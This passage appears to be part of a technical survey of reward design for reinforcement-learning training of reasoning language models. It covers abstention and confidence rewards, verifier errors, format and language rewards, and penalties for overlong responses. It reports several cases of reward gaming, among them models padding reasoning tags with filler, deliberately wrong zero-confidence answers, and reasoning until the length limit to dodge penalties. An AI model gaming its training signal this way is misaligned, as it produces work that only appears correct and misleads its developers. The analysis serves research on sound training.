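| Qwen2.5-7B, with retrieved documents | binary | 47.9 | 50.1 | 2.0 |
| | three levels | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | binary | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
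| | three levels | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

Training with the binary reward made the models almost stop declining to answer. Adding the third reward level removed well over half of the wrong answers but also lowered the share of correct answers by 6 to 10 points. The models avoided between three and eight wrong answers for each correct one lost, which is a net benefit if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good.

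Changing the reward for declining moved the Llama model's behavior in the direction the formula predicts. These results are for CRAG with retrieved documents:

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 for declining to answer because it gave the best truthfulness score. But they define that score as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so a reward of 0 matches the test exactly. If the test also gave half a point for declining, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The right reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do where people will use the model.

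They also tried rewarding the model with +1 for declining to answer questions that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. This lowered average truthfulness from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels marking which questions the model couldn't answer, which stayed fixed while its knowledge changed.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty for wrong answers instead. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles with Dr. GRPO, which preserves the threshold because it subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Without a penalty, the model answered every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty λ between 1 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model declined to answer 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With λ = 20, it declined every puzzle.

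That collapse is the main danger of this reward. Early in training, the model's chance of being right rarely reaches 95%, so declining is its best choice. Once all responses in a group decline, they all earn 0, and the group contains no correct answers for the model to learn from. In the run with λ = 10, the model nearly collapsed, declining 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300. Starting with a small penalty and raising it as accuracy improves should reduce the risk.

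On harder MATH problems, Qwen3.5-4B showed a similar trade-off:

| Penalty λ | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | near 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and lowered correct answers by one point. Raising the penalty to 10 lowered correct answers by another 25 points and wrong answers by another 3.5, which makes sense only if a wrong answer does that much more harm than a correct answer does good. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model with the penalty, λ, stated in the prompt so that users could adjust it later, but the model's behavior changed only slightly with the stated value.

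### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of deciding whether to answer, the model can always answer and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR. With $y = 1$ for a correct answer, $y = 0$ for a wrong one and $c$ for the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. At 90% confidence, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one gets −0.81. At 50% confidence, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25.

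To see why honesty pays, let the answer be correct with probability $p$. The average reward is

$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2$$

The derivative of the average reward with respect to $c$ is $2(p - c)$, so the average reward is highest when the model states a confidence of $c = p$. It then equals $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence. Replacing the Brier term with a logarithmic score, another common measure of forecasts, brings the problem back even with the correctness term. An honest model with probability $p$ of being correct then earns $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ on average, which is negative for any $p$ below about 65%. On those questions, the model would do better to give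 a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues show that the scoring rule has to be bounded to preserve the incentive to answer correctly.

Even the Brier version weakens the incentive on hard problems. At the same stated confidence $c$, a correct answer earns $2c$ more than a wrong one. At 10% confidence the gap is 0.2, compared with 1 for a binary score, so an advantage that only subtracts the group mean reinforces a rare success a fifth as strongly. Also dividing by the group's standard deviation restores the gap if all responses in the group state the same confidence. However, the model can still learn from a group in which every answer is wrong, because the less confident answers earn more.

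The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B on either 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, or 15,000 mathematics problems. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the binary-trained model's answers are correct.

| Test | Accuracy: binary | Accuracy: RLCR | Calibration error: binary | Calibration error: binary plus classifier | Calibration error: RLCR |
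|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Six other sets, after HotpotQA training | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

RLCR lost little or no accuracy and made the stated confidence far more reliable, though an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. On mathematics, the classifier did as well as RLCR overall and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a developer who can run a second model can keep the binary reward. Prompting the binary-trained model to analyze its uncertainty reduced the error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), extends the approach by also using the confidence the model expresses about its reasoning.

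Instead of rewarding abstention, a developer can train the model to state its confidence. The application then shows an answer only if the confidence exceeds λ/(1+λ), and the developer can change λ without retraining. Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on MATH. A model trained in the style of RLCR did as well as their abstention model when wrong answers carried no penalty, but did worse when there was a penalty, especially a high one. Training for a known penalty seems to work better than applying a threshold afterwards, although the evidence comes from the developers of the abstention method.

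### When the verifier makes mistakes

Suppose the verifier rejects a share $f$ of correct answers and accepts a share $e$ of wrong ones. An answer that is correct with probability $p$ then passes with probability

$$p(1-f) + (1-p)e = e + (1-f-e)\,p$$

With a binary score, random errors of this kind weaken the signal without reversing it. If $f$ is 10% and $e$ is 5%, the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.85. Systematic errors do more damage, because if the verifier always accepts a certain trick, the model learns it as if it were a correct answer.

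Abstention rewards are much more sensitive to correct answers that the verifier rejects. If $e$ is zero, the threshold for answering rises from λ/(1+λ) to that value divided by $1-f$. With $f$ at 10%, the threshold is 56% for λ = 1 and 93% for λ = 5. For λ = 10 it is 101%, so the model should decline even when it is certain of its answer.

When *TruthRL* replaced its language-model verifier with simple rules, the model answered 3.6% of the CRAG questions incorrectly and almost none correctly, and declined the rest. Rules for comparing text often reject correct answers worded differently from the reference. For a model that is right 60% of the time, rejecting one in five correct answers is enough to make declining the better choice at λ = 1.

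A confidence-scoring reward does not collapse in this way, but it trains the model to estimate how likely the verifier is to accept an answer, rather than how likely the answer is to be correct. If $f$ is 10%, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 81% confidence in an answer that has a 90% chance of being correct. Developers should measure $f$ before they interpret a stated confidence as the probability that an answer is correct.

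Partial credit offers some protection against faulty tests. If each test independently has a 1% chance of expecting the wrong output, about 10% of problems with ten tests and 40% of problems with fifty tests contain at least one faulty test. A binary score gives correct programs 0 on all of those problems. If the score is instead the share of tests passed, a correct program that fails one faulty test out of ten still earns 0.9 and usually ranks first. Adding tests catches more wrong programs, but under a binary score it also causes more correct programs to earn 0. Tests that are too easy give wrong programs full marks under either score.

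Graded matching also helps when the verifier requires an exact value. If the correct call has "New York City" and the response has "NYC", the booking earns 1.8 out of 3 instead of nothing. But a wrong city would earn the same score, so improving how the verifier compares values is better than scoring more generously.

### Choosing a correctness score

A binary score is the best-supported choice for code and mathematics with a reliable verifier, as long as the model sometimes succeeds. Rewarding the share of tests passed makes sense as a warm-up when almost every group fails, before switching to the binary score once full solutions appear. It is also a reasonable fallback when many problems have faulty tests that nobody can repair.

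Graded matching suits tool calls when the model rarely gets every argument right and the training data lists the correct calls. There is less reason to give partial credit if the model already produces exact matches in most groups, particularly when a nearly correct call would do harm.

An abstention reward is appropriate when the developer knows roughly how harmful a wrong answer is and the verifier rarely rejects correct answers. Rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer are a safe starting point under either normalizer. With larger penalties, a mean-only advantage keeps the intended abstention threshold. If the harm from errors differs between users or may change later, a confidence-scoring reward with the Brier term is more flexible, provided the application uses the stated confidence.

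## Setting format and language rewards against correctness

A correctness score is useful only if the verifier can find the answer. A reasoning model may try several candidate answers over thousands of tokens, and a verifier that compares strings has to identify the final one. Developers therefore tell the model to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a LaTeX box, and its reasoning between a pair of tags. Many also add a format reward for following these instructions.

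The tags separate the reasoning from the answer, so an application can hide the reasoning and a developer can score the two parts differently. In DeepSeek-R1's training, the helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, so that it would interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.

A format is much easier to learn than mathematics. If it pays too well, training can favor tidy wrong answers over untidy right ones.

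### DeepSeek-R1's accuracy and format rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* adds the accuracy and format rewards with equal weight. The format reward covers only the tags around the reasoning. The verifier reads the answer from a box, so a correct boxed answer can earn the accuracy reward without the tags, but a tagged response without a box would normally earn only the format reward.

If the correctness and format rewards are each 0 or 1, the total is 0, 1 or 2. Tang and colleagues use these values for Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, as does *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026). A wrong answer in the right format then gets the same total reward as a right answer without the required tags.

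The format reward has the most influence on problems the model rarely solves. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that training with a binary reward implicitly weights each question by the model's accuracy on it. A format reward likewise weights each question by how often the model follows the format. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and follows the format 50% of the time, the format term has fifty times the weight of the accuracy term. Most groups on that problem contain no correct answer, so the model can learn only from differences in format.

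On such problems, a model can get half the maximum reward by writing a few words between the tags and then guessing. To prevent this, *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* gives the format reward only if the reasoning has at least 100 characters. This rules out empty reasoning, but 100 characters is only about one sentence, so a model can still meet the minimum with filler.

Weighting the format and correctness rewards equally did not obviously harm DeepSeek-R1-Zero, probably because a capable model soon follows the format almost every time. Once every response in a group is well-formed, the format reward no longer affects the advantages. Its weight therefore matters mainly early in training, and later only if the model keeps breaking the format.

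### The language-consistency reward

DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single response. When training its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a third reward, which it calculated from the words of the reasoning:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

DeepSeek added this fraction directly to the other rewards for both reasoning problems and general requests. If the accuracy and format rewards are each worth 1, a correct, well-formed response with 90% of its words in the target language receives 2.9 instead of 3. Raising the share from 90% to 100% adds as much to the average reward as raising the pass rate by 10 percentage points.

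Group-std normalization can make the language reward even stronger. If every response to an easy problem is correct and well-formed, but half of them contain 2% foreign words, this small difference alone produces advantages of +1 and −1.

The supplement to the Nature version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), compares training with and without the language reward. DeepSeek ran both on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that had learned from the same kind of starting examples. Language consistency stayed stable with the reward but gradually worsened during training without it. Accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition was about the same in both runs, while the score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench was slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted the lower score because readers prefer reasoning in one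 language.

This is good evidence that the reward works, but weak evidence of how much it reduces correctness, because the comparison used one small model. The full-size DeepSeek-R1 might lose more or less.

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), by contrast, concluded in *Logic-RL* that language mixing hinders reasoning, which implies that suppressing it should raise accuracy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Responses containing certain words from other languages generally had lower answer scores. However, hard puzzles could cause both the mixing and the wrong answers. DeepSeek changed the reward and measured the result, so its finding that discouraging mixing slightly reduces performance deserves more trust.

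*Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on its first reasoning model, describes a reward for keeping to one language. In early experiments without any language constraint, the model often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages. During training, a program removed formulas and code from the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and a classifier identified the language of each part. If all three were in the same language, the response earned an extra reward of 0.1. According to Mistral, this made the model follow the user's language with little mixing while maintaining its reasoning performance.

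The two rewards also differ in how they treat occasional foreign words. DeepSeek's fraction falls with each one, while Mistral's classifier assigns a single language to the whole passage, so a stray word in long reasoning probably doesn't lower the reward. The fraction suits a developer who wants no mixing at all, while the classifier suits one who mainly wants the right language.

*R3S* (2026), which trains models to reason in many languages, penalizes format and language errors much more heavily. A correct answer earns 1 only if the reasoning and the answer are both in the target language, the format is right and the text does not repeat itself. A wrong answer that meets these conditions earns 0.1, and everything else earns 0. A correct solution in the wrong language therefore scores lower than a wrong answer that meets the conditions. This makes sense when the goal of training is to reason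 in the target language, but for a general reasoning model it would leave many correct solutions unrewarded.

### Bonus, gate or penalty

DeepSeek adds a format bonus to the accuracy reward. Mistral uses a gate, meaning that a malformed response earns 0 and the verifier never looks at its answer. To pass, a response has to

- begin with the opening reasoning tag and contain exactly one pair of these tags,
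- give the final answer in a box after the reasoning, if the problem is mathematical,
- include a code block labeled with its programming language, if the problem asks for code.

A response that passes earns 0.1, and a correct answer adds 0.9.

Xie and colleagues score format and answer separately. The format score is 1 or −1. The answer score is 2 for a correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one, and −2 if the answer is missing or the program cannot parse it. The program checks the answer only after the format has passed, so a malformed response receives a total of −1 if it gets no answer score, or −3 if its answer counts as missing. The paper's description fits both readings.

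The table gives the total reward in the four possible cases, excluding the language and length terms. The DeepSeek column assumes that each part of the reward is either 1 or 0 and that the verifier can extract the answer even when the tags are missing.

| Response | Bonus (DeepSeek-R1) | Gate (Magistral) | Penalties (Logic-RL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and well-formed | 2 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Wrong but well-formed | 1 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
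| Correct but malformed | 1 | 0 | −1 or −3 |
| Wrong and malformed | 0 | 0 | −1 or −3 |

A well-formed wrong answer scores the same as a malformed correct one under DeepSeek's bonus, and higher under the other two schemes. A developer using a bonus can change this ranking by adjusting its weight. If good format earns 0.2, the malformed correct answer scores 1 and the well-formed wrong answer scores 0.2. A gate that gives any reward for good format always ranks the well-formed wrong answer higher, because the malformed one gets no credit for being correct.

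This ranking can be reasonable, because a correct answer has little value if the software that will use the model cannot extract it. The ranking does harm when it often reinforces wrong answers, and how often that happens depends on where their reward falls between the lowest and highest rewards.

Suppose 20% of a model's responses to a problem are correct, whatever their format. An advantage that subtracts the group mean reinforces a well-formed wrong answer if its reward is above that mean, which happens when enough of the other responses are malformed:

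| Reward values | Well-formed wrong answers become more likely when |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 20% of responses are malformed |
| Magistral | over 64% are malformed |
| Logic-RL, malformed = −1 | over 58% are malformed |
| Logic-RL, malformed = −3 | over 22% are malformed |

(Xie and colleagues trained with another algorithm, REINFORCE++, so the last two rows show how their values would act under GRPO.)

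With Mistral's values, training reinforces wrong answers only when most responses are malformed, and at that stage the model needs to learn the format. With DeepSeek's values, this happens once malformed responses outnumber correct ones. At a pass rate of 1%, the threshold share of malformed responses falls to 1% for DeepSeek's values and about 8% for Mistral's, so on very hard problems even a small bonus teaches mostly format.

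Mistral's normalization limits this effect. If all responses in a group are wrong and half are malformed, group-std normalization would scale the 0.1 reward gap to advantages of ±1. Mistral instead normalizes over a whole minibatch (the part of the batch used for one update), so the gap stays one ninth as large as the 0.9 reward for correctness. Mistral also discards zero-variance groups, but a group whose responses differ only in format or language has some variance, so it stays in the batch.

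Other papers also use the small-bonus gate. *R3S* gives the same rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0 under its wider set of conditions. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), which cites *Logic-RL* as the model for its rewards, gives 0.1 for following the format and a further 1 if the answer is also correct. None of these papers tests its values against alternatives, so the case for the small-bonus gate rests on the arithmetic.

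### When the format is too strict

A gate or a penalty depends on the model being able to follow the format often enough to be rewarded for its correct answers. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when it cannot. They trained base models with GRPO on grade-school and competition mathematics and compared two rewards. One gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of format. The other gave −1 to any response that broke a strict format requirement, such as boxing the final answer.

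With the strict reward, responses from Llama-3.1-8B quickly got longer without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. Zeng and colleagues explain that base models often solve problems without following the format, so the penalty discourages correct solutions.

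An example shows how badly this can go. Suppose only two of eight responses are well-formed, one correct and one wrong, and three of the six malformed ones are also correct. If a well-formed wrong answer earns 0, the strict reward and group-std normalization give these advantages:

| Response | Strict format | Correctness only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and well-formed (1) | +2.33 | +1 |
| Wrong but well-formed (1) | +0.90 | −1 |
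| Correct but malformed (3) | −0.54 | +1 |
| Wrong and malformed (3) | −0.54 | −1 |

Three of the four correct solutions become less likely, and one wrong answer becomes more likely. In the earlier comparison at a pass rate of 20%, these values would start to reinforce well-formed wrong answers once 17% of responses are malformed, a lower threshold than for any of the other schemes.

This explanation fits Llama better than Qwen, which already followed the format and so had few correct solutions to lose to formatting errors. Qwen's reasoning may have been shorter because the format penalty also penalized long responses. A response cut off at the length limit ends before its boxed answer, so it counts as malformed and earns −1 instead of the 0 it would get under the plain reward. Zeng and colleagues didn't test this.

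The experiment gives clear evidence against using a penalty of −1 for a model that cannot yet follow the format. It gives weaker evidence about smaller amounts. It did not test a bonus of 0.1 or a gate without a penalty, and it covered only two models.

The format can also conflict with the way a model already writes. Xie and colleagues first tried Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which tended to write blocks of Python code that broke their format. They removed the system prompt and penalized some styles of markup, but neither fully solved the problem, and they chose a different model. It is easier to change the format to suit the model. Xie and colleagues also recommend ending the prompt with the opening reasoning tag, which makes the format much easier for a base model to follow because the first step is already done.

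### When the format is too loose

Tang and colleagues had the opposite problem. They compared two format rules on their 104-billion-parameter model. The looser rule required only a pair of tags around the reasoning, with the answer somewhere after it. The stricter rule also required tags around the answer, and the response had to end immediately after the last tag.

Under the looser rule, responses quickly became longer while the reward stayed flat. The researchers read the responses and found that the model gave its answer and then kept producing garbled text without stopping. The stricter rule prevented this by giving credit only to responses that stopped properly, and the researchers used it in every stage of training.

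Under the loose rule, if a correct solution ends in a thousand tokens of nonsense, training makes the nonsense more likely along with the solution. The reward doesn't favor stopping after the answer, since the verifier has already found it. This increase in length differs from the increase caused by how the loss averages over tokens, because the extra text comes after the answer and adds no reasoning.

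Xie and colleagues found many other gaps in their early rules. The model

- skipped the reasoning and answered at once,
- put its reasoning inside the answer tags,
- guessed repeatedly,
- went back to reasoning after it had given an answer,
- filled the reasoning section by repeating the question or with a phrase such as "thinking process here".

They closed these gaps one by one, for example by requiring each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order. By their own assessment, the final version is nearly unhackable. It is harder for a program to check whether the reasoning is genuine than to check the tags.

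SimpleRL-Zoo supports looser format rules and Ring-Zero supports stricter ones, but they concern different requirements. In SimpleRL-Zoo, Llama-3.1-8B struggled to box its answers, and the penalty for leaving out the box discouraged correct solutions. In Ring-Zero, Tang and colleagues' model could follow the stricter rule and lost only worthless text. A good format rule requires one answer that the verifier can find and a response that ends. Any further rule should have a use in the finished application, because each one can cause a correct solution to go unrewarded.

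### Reducing or dropping the format reward

Reasoning models can learn without a separate format reward. Zeng and colleagues trained ten base models with a reward for correctness alone, and all ten improved. The average score on their mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 40.3% to 55.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) also uses only a binary correctness reward, for mathematics, code, science, logic and other tasks. For most of them, the prompt specifies that the answer should go in a box, in tags or in a structured data block, and the verifier checks for it there. A correct answer in the wrong place probably gets 0, so the verifier still acts as a gate. Unlike Mistral's gate, it gives no reward for a well-formatted wrong answer, which removes the incentive to write well-formatted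 guesses. However, a model that never gets the format right receives no training signal.

Before training, a developer can sample a few hundred responses and count how many follow the format. If nearly all do, the prompt alone is enough and a format reward would add little. This is often true of models already trained on formatted examples. If many responses break the format but the verifier can still extract their answers, a correctness-only reward avoids penalizing good solutions.

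If the verifier can't read the model's answers, a simpler format is the first thing to try. A format bonus of about 0.1 can then teach the model any parts of the format it doesn't follow from the prompt alone. The bonus should not be combined with a penalty for malformed responses, and preferably the normalizer should not divide by the group's standard deviation. The developer can remove the bonus once the model follows the format reliably.

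A better verifier can also reduce the need for strict rules. For science questions, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model to judge whether a response matches the meaning of the reference answer. Tang and colleagues switched to a language-model judge when their problems became harder and correct answers could take several forms. They still kept the format reward, because judging correctness does not make a response stop.

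After the format reward is removed, the correctness reward still enforces any formatting the verifier needs to find the answer. For example, if the verifier reads the boxed answer, a model that stops boxing its answers loses reward at once. The correctness reward doesn't enforce reasoning tags if the verifier can find the answer without them, so a developer who needs the tags should keep a small reward for them or give the correctness reward only when they are present.

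The language reward needs to stay for the whole run. In DeepSeek's experiment, language consistency got worse during training without this reward, which suggests that learning to solve problems encourages the model to mix languages. A model that has learned to write in one language may start mixing again if the reward is removed. If nobody will read the reasoning, the developer can leave the reward out and avoid a possible loss of accuracy.

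## Penalizing responses that reach the length limit

Developers cap the number of tokens in a response because a few very long responses can hold up a whole training step. A response that reaches the cap usually ends before giving a final answer, so the verifier has nothing to check. The response may be a sound solution that needed another thousand tokens, or one sentence repeated hundreds of times.

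Developers can score truncated responses as wrong, leave them out of the loss, or add a penalty that starts before the limit and grows as the response approaches it.

### Scoring a truncated response as wrong

Truncated responses are usually scored as wrong. *DAPO* describes the result as reward noise, because sound reasoning can lose reward just for being too long. This may mislead the model about whether the reasoning was valid.

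The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open reasoning models, works out what this scoring rewards. Let $s$ be the share of responses that finish within the limit and $a$ the accuracy of those that finish. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward is

$$J = s \cdot a$$

Training can raise the average reward by increasing either the share of responses that finish or the accuracy of those that do. If 60% of responses finish and half of those are correct, the average reward is 0.30. If 90% finish with the same accuracy, it is 0.45, although the model has become no better at mathematics.

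Skywork's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model started training with a limit of 8,000 tokens per response, which truncated about 40% of its responses. Over the first 100 steps, the average reward rose because far fewer responses hit the limit, but the accuracy of finished responses fell sharply. Part of that fall may have occurred because attempts at hard problems that were previously truncated now finished, often with a wrong answer.

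The pressure to finish shortened responses while accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed similar. When tested with room for 32,000 tokens, the model averaged about 5,400 tokens per response after this stage, compared with 12,500 before. Length and accuracy both rose again in later stages with higher limits. *PAEC* (2026) also describes the limit as an implicit pressure against long responses. Its limit was only 3,072 tokens, and about a tenth of its responses were truncated early in training, with fewer truncated later.

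### Leaving truncated responses out of the loss

Masking, which *DAPO* calls overlong filtering, sets a truncated response's advantage to zero. The software can still count the response when it computes the group's mean and standard deviation, or it can exclude it there too. Here are the advantages in a group of eight with three correct, two wrong and three truncated responses, using group-std normalization:

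| Treatment of truncated responses | Correct | Wrong | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as wrong | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Masked, but counted in the statistics | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Masked and not counted | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0 |

The difference is easiest to see with a mean-only advantage and a large group. The gradient $\nabla s$ is the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ with truncated responses contributing zero, so the expected updates are

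- $s\nabla a + a\nabla s$ if truncated responses count as wrong,
- $s\nabla a + (1-s)\,a\nabla s$ if they are masked but counted,
- $s\nabla a$ if they are masked and not counted.

The term with $\nabla s$ pushes the model to finish its responses. Masking without counting removes this term, so training improves only the accuracy of responses that finish. Masking with counting keeps a fraction $1-s$ of the term, which is 40% when 40% of responses are truncated but only 5% when 5% are.

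Skywork's developers tested all three treatments on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a limit of 8,000 tokens. When they masked truncated responses without counting them, the accuracy of finished responses kept rising, but so did the truncated share, and overall training accuracy fell. The developers call this a form of reward hacking. Wrong answers are penalized but truncated responses are not, so on a problem it is likely to get wrong, the model can avoid the penalty by reasoning until it reaches the limit, as if it had the option to decline. When truncated responses were masked but still counted, the results fell between those of the other two treatments, as the formulas predict. At a test limit of 32,000 tokens, all three models were equally accurate on AIME 2024, and the final recipe uses no mask.

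*rStar2-Agent* (2025), which trains a 14-billion-parameter model to use code tools in mathematics, reports a similar failure. Masking brought no benefit and increased the share of truncated responses, many of which contained repeated text. When the developers gave truncated responses a negative reward instead, the share fell within a few steps of each spike.

Masking did help in some runs with tight limits. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), from NVIDIA, compares masking with a negative reward at four limits during the training of a 7-billion-parameter model:

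| Limit | Effect of masking |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | clear gain |
| 16,000 | smaller gain |
| 24,000 | almost none |
| 32,000 | loss |

At first, about 30% of responses exceeded the 8,000-token limit, so giving all of them negative rewards would have added a lot of noise. At 32,000 tokens, the model trained without masking scored 71.4% on AIME 2024 and 48.0% on a recent version of LiveCodeBench, while the model trained with masking scored 70.2% and 45.1%. The AIME gap is small, since each score has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The unmasked model still did at least as well in tests that allowed 64,000 tokens, which is evidence against the idea that masking prepares a model for longer reasoning.

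In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu and colleagues also found that masking truncated responses helped substantially with a limit of 8,000 tokens but little with 20,000, where it made responses longer. At the higher limit, more of the truncated responses were repetitive or unable to end, which a penalty ought to discourage. One result does favor masking, because the share of truncated responses that repeated without ending grew during ordinary training and fell with masking. They suggest that the model learns better where to stop if training doesn't punish unfinished reasoning. The share could also have fallen because more non-repetitive responses reached the limit.

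Skywork and *rStar2-Agent* saw no gain at 8,000 tokens either, so the length limit alone doesn't explain the results. Their models and training data differ too much for us to identify the cause.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, try a compromise for programming problems. They mask a truncated response only if its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before, and then only with a set probability. When they masked every truncated response, accuracy rose quickly and then fell, while response lengths moved toward the limit. Partial masking was more stable and ended with higher accuracy, although masking 30% made responses grow about as fast as masking all of them.

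The repetition check is crude. If it requires an exact match, it catches a loop of 64 tokens but misses one of 50, because 128 is a multiple of 64 but not of 50. A more sensitive check can flag useful repetition. When *rStar2-Agent* reduced the sampling of correct responses with repeated word sequences, reasoning scores fell, partly because the check flagged similar tool calls that the model had made to verify its results.

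### DAPO's graded penalty

DAPO's soft overlong punishment adds a length term to the correctness score:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & |o| \le 16{,}384 \\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384 - |o|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < |o| \le 20{,}480 \\[4pt] -1 & |o| > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

Here $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Generation stops at 20,480 tokens, where the middle line has already reached −1. With DAPO's correctness scores of 1 and −1, the total rewards are

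| Length in tokens | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| up to 16,384 | 1 | −1 |
| 17,408 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| 18,432 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480, finished | 0 | −2 |
| 20,480, truncated | – | −2 |

The penalty works by making responses shorter before they reach the limit. It doesn't remove the noise, because a sound solution cut off at the limit now scores −2 instead of −1. Without the penalty, a correct response of 20,400 tokens earns as much as one of 5,000, and a slightly longer attempt drops straight to −1. The penalty makes the reward start to fall 4,096 tokens before the limit, while the model can still earn credit for finishing.

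The extra deduction has a side effect on hard problems. Suppose a group of eight has one correct response, four short wrong ones and three truncated ones. The truncated responses pull the mean reward down to −1.125, so a short wrong answer at −1 is above average:

| Response | Truncated scored −1 | Truncated scored −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (1) | +2.65 | +2.29 |
| Short and wrong (4) | −0.38 | +0.13 |
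| Truncated (3) | −0.38 | −0.94 |

Training then makes quick wrong answers more likely. If every finished response is short enough to avoid the penalty, this happens whenever

$$f\,t > g\,p$$

where $f$ is the largest deduction, $t$ the truncated share, $g$ the gap between the scores for correct and wrong, and $p$ the pass rate. With DAPO's values of $f = 1$ and $g = 2$, truncated responses have to outnumber correct ones by more than two to one. At a pass rate of 5%, a truncated share above 10% is enough.

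A developer can avoid this by deducting for length only from correct responses, as Khatri and colleagues did when they tested a DAPO-style penalty. Truncated and short wrong responses then both earn −1, the lowest possible reward, so neither can be above average. The drawback is that a finished wrong response of 20,000 tokens earns the same reward as one of 2,000.

*DAPO* reports that masking made training significantly more stable and more accurate. In its table of successive gains, masking adds six points on AIME 2024 and the graded penalty adds three. Although the table is cumulative, which suggests that the final recipe contains both, a note in verl's *Recipe* (2025), the guide to reproducing DAPO, explains that most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without masking because it partly overlaps with the graded penalty. The published code also omits masking. The six-point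 gain therefore applies to an early version of the recipe, and developers who want to reproduce DAPO's best result should use the graded penalty without masking.

Two descriptions of the settings can mislead. The text of verl's guide describes the penalty as applying to tokens beyond the maximum response length, but its code applies it over the last 4,096 tokens before that maximum, as the paper does. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* describes the value 1.0 as a penalty per excess token. Read literally, this would deduct 4,096 points from a truncated response, but in DAPO's formula 1.0 is the largest total deduction. Printing the rewards for a few known lengths before training would reveal either mistake.

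### Groups that differ only in length

If every response in a group is correct, only the length penalty can make their rewards differ. For example, if three of four correct responses are under 16,384 tokens and the fourth is 18,432 tokens, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. Group-std normalization converts these to advantages of +0.58 for each shorter response and −1.73 for the long one, the same advantage it would get if it were the only wrong answer in the group.

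A smaller penalty factor doesn't help, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. *APR* (2026), which presents a method for reducing redundant reasoning, also points this out. Even a response 41 tokens into the penalty zone, with a deduction of 0.01, would get an advantage of −1.73. If the advantage were computed by subtracting only the group mean, the 18,432-token response would get −0.375 and the shorter ones +0.125, and halving the penalty factor would halve both.

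DAPO avoids the problem because its dynamic sampling filters groups by accuracy rather than total reward, so it discards the group above even though its rewards are unequal. It also discards groups in which every answer is wrong, where the penalty would only favor short wrong answers over long ones. *APR* adopts DAPO for this reason.

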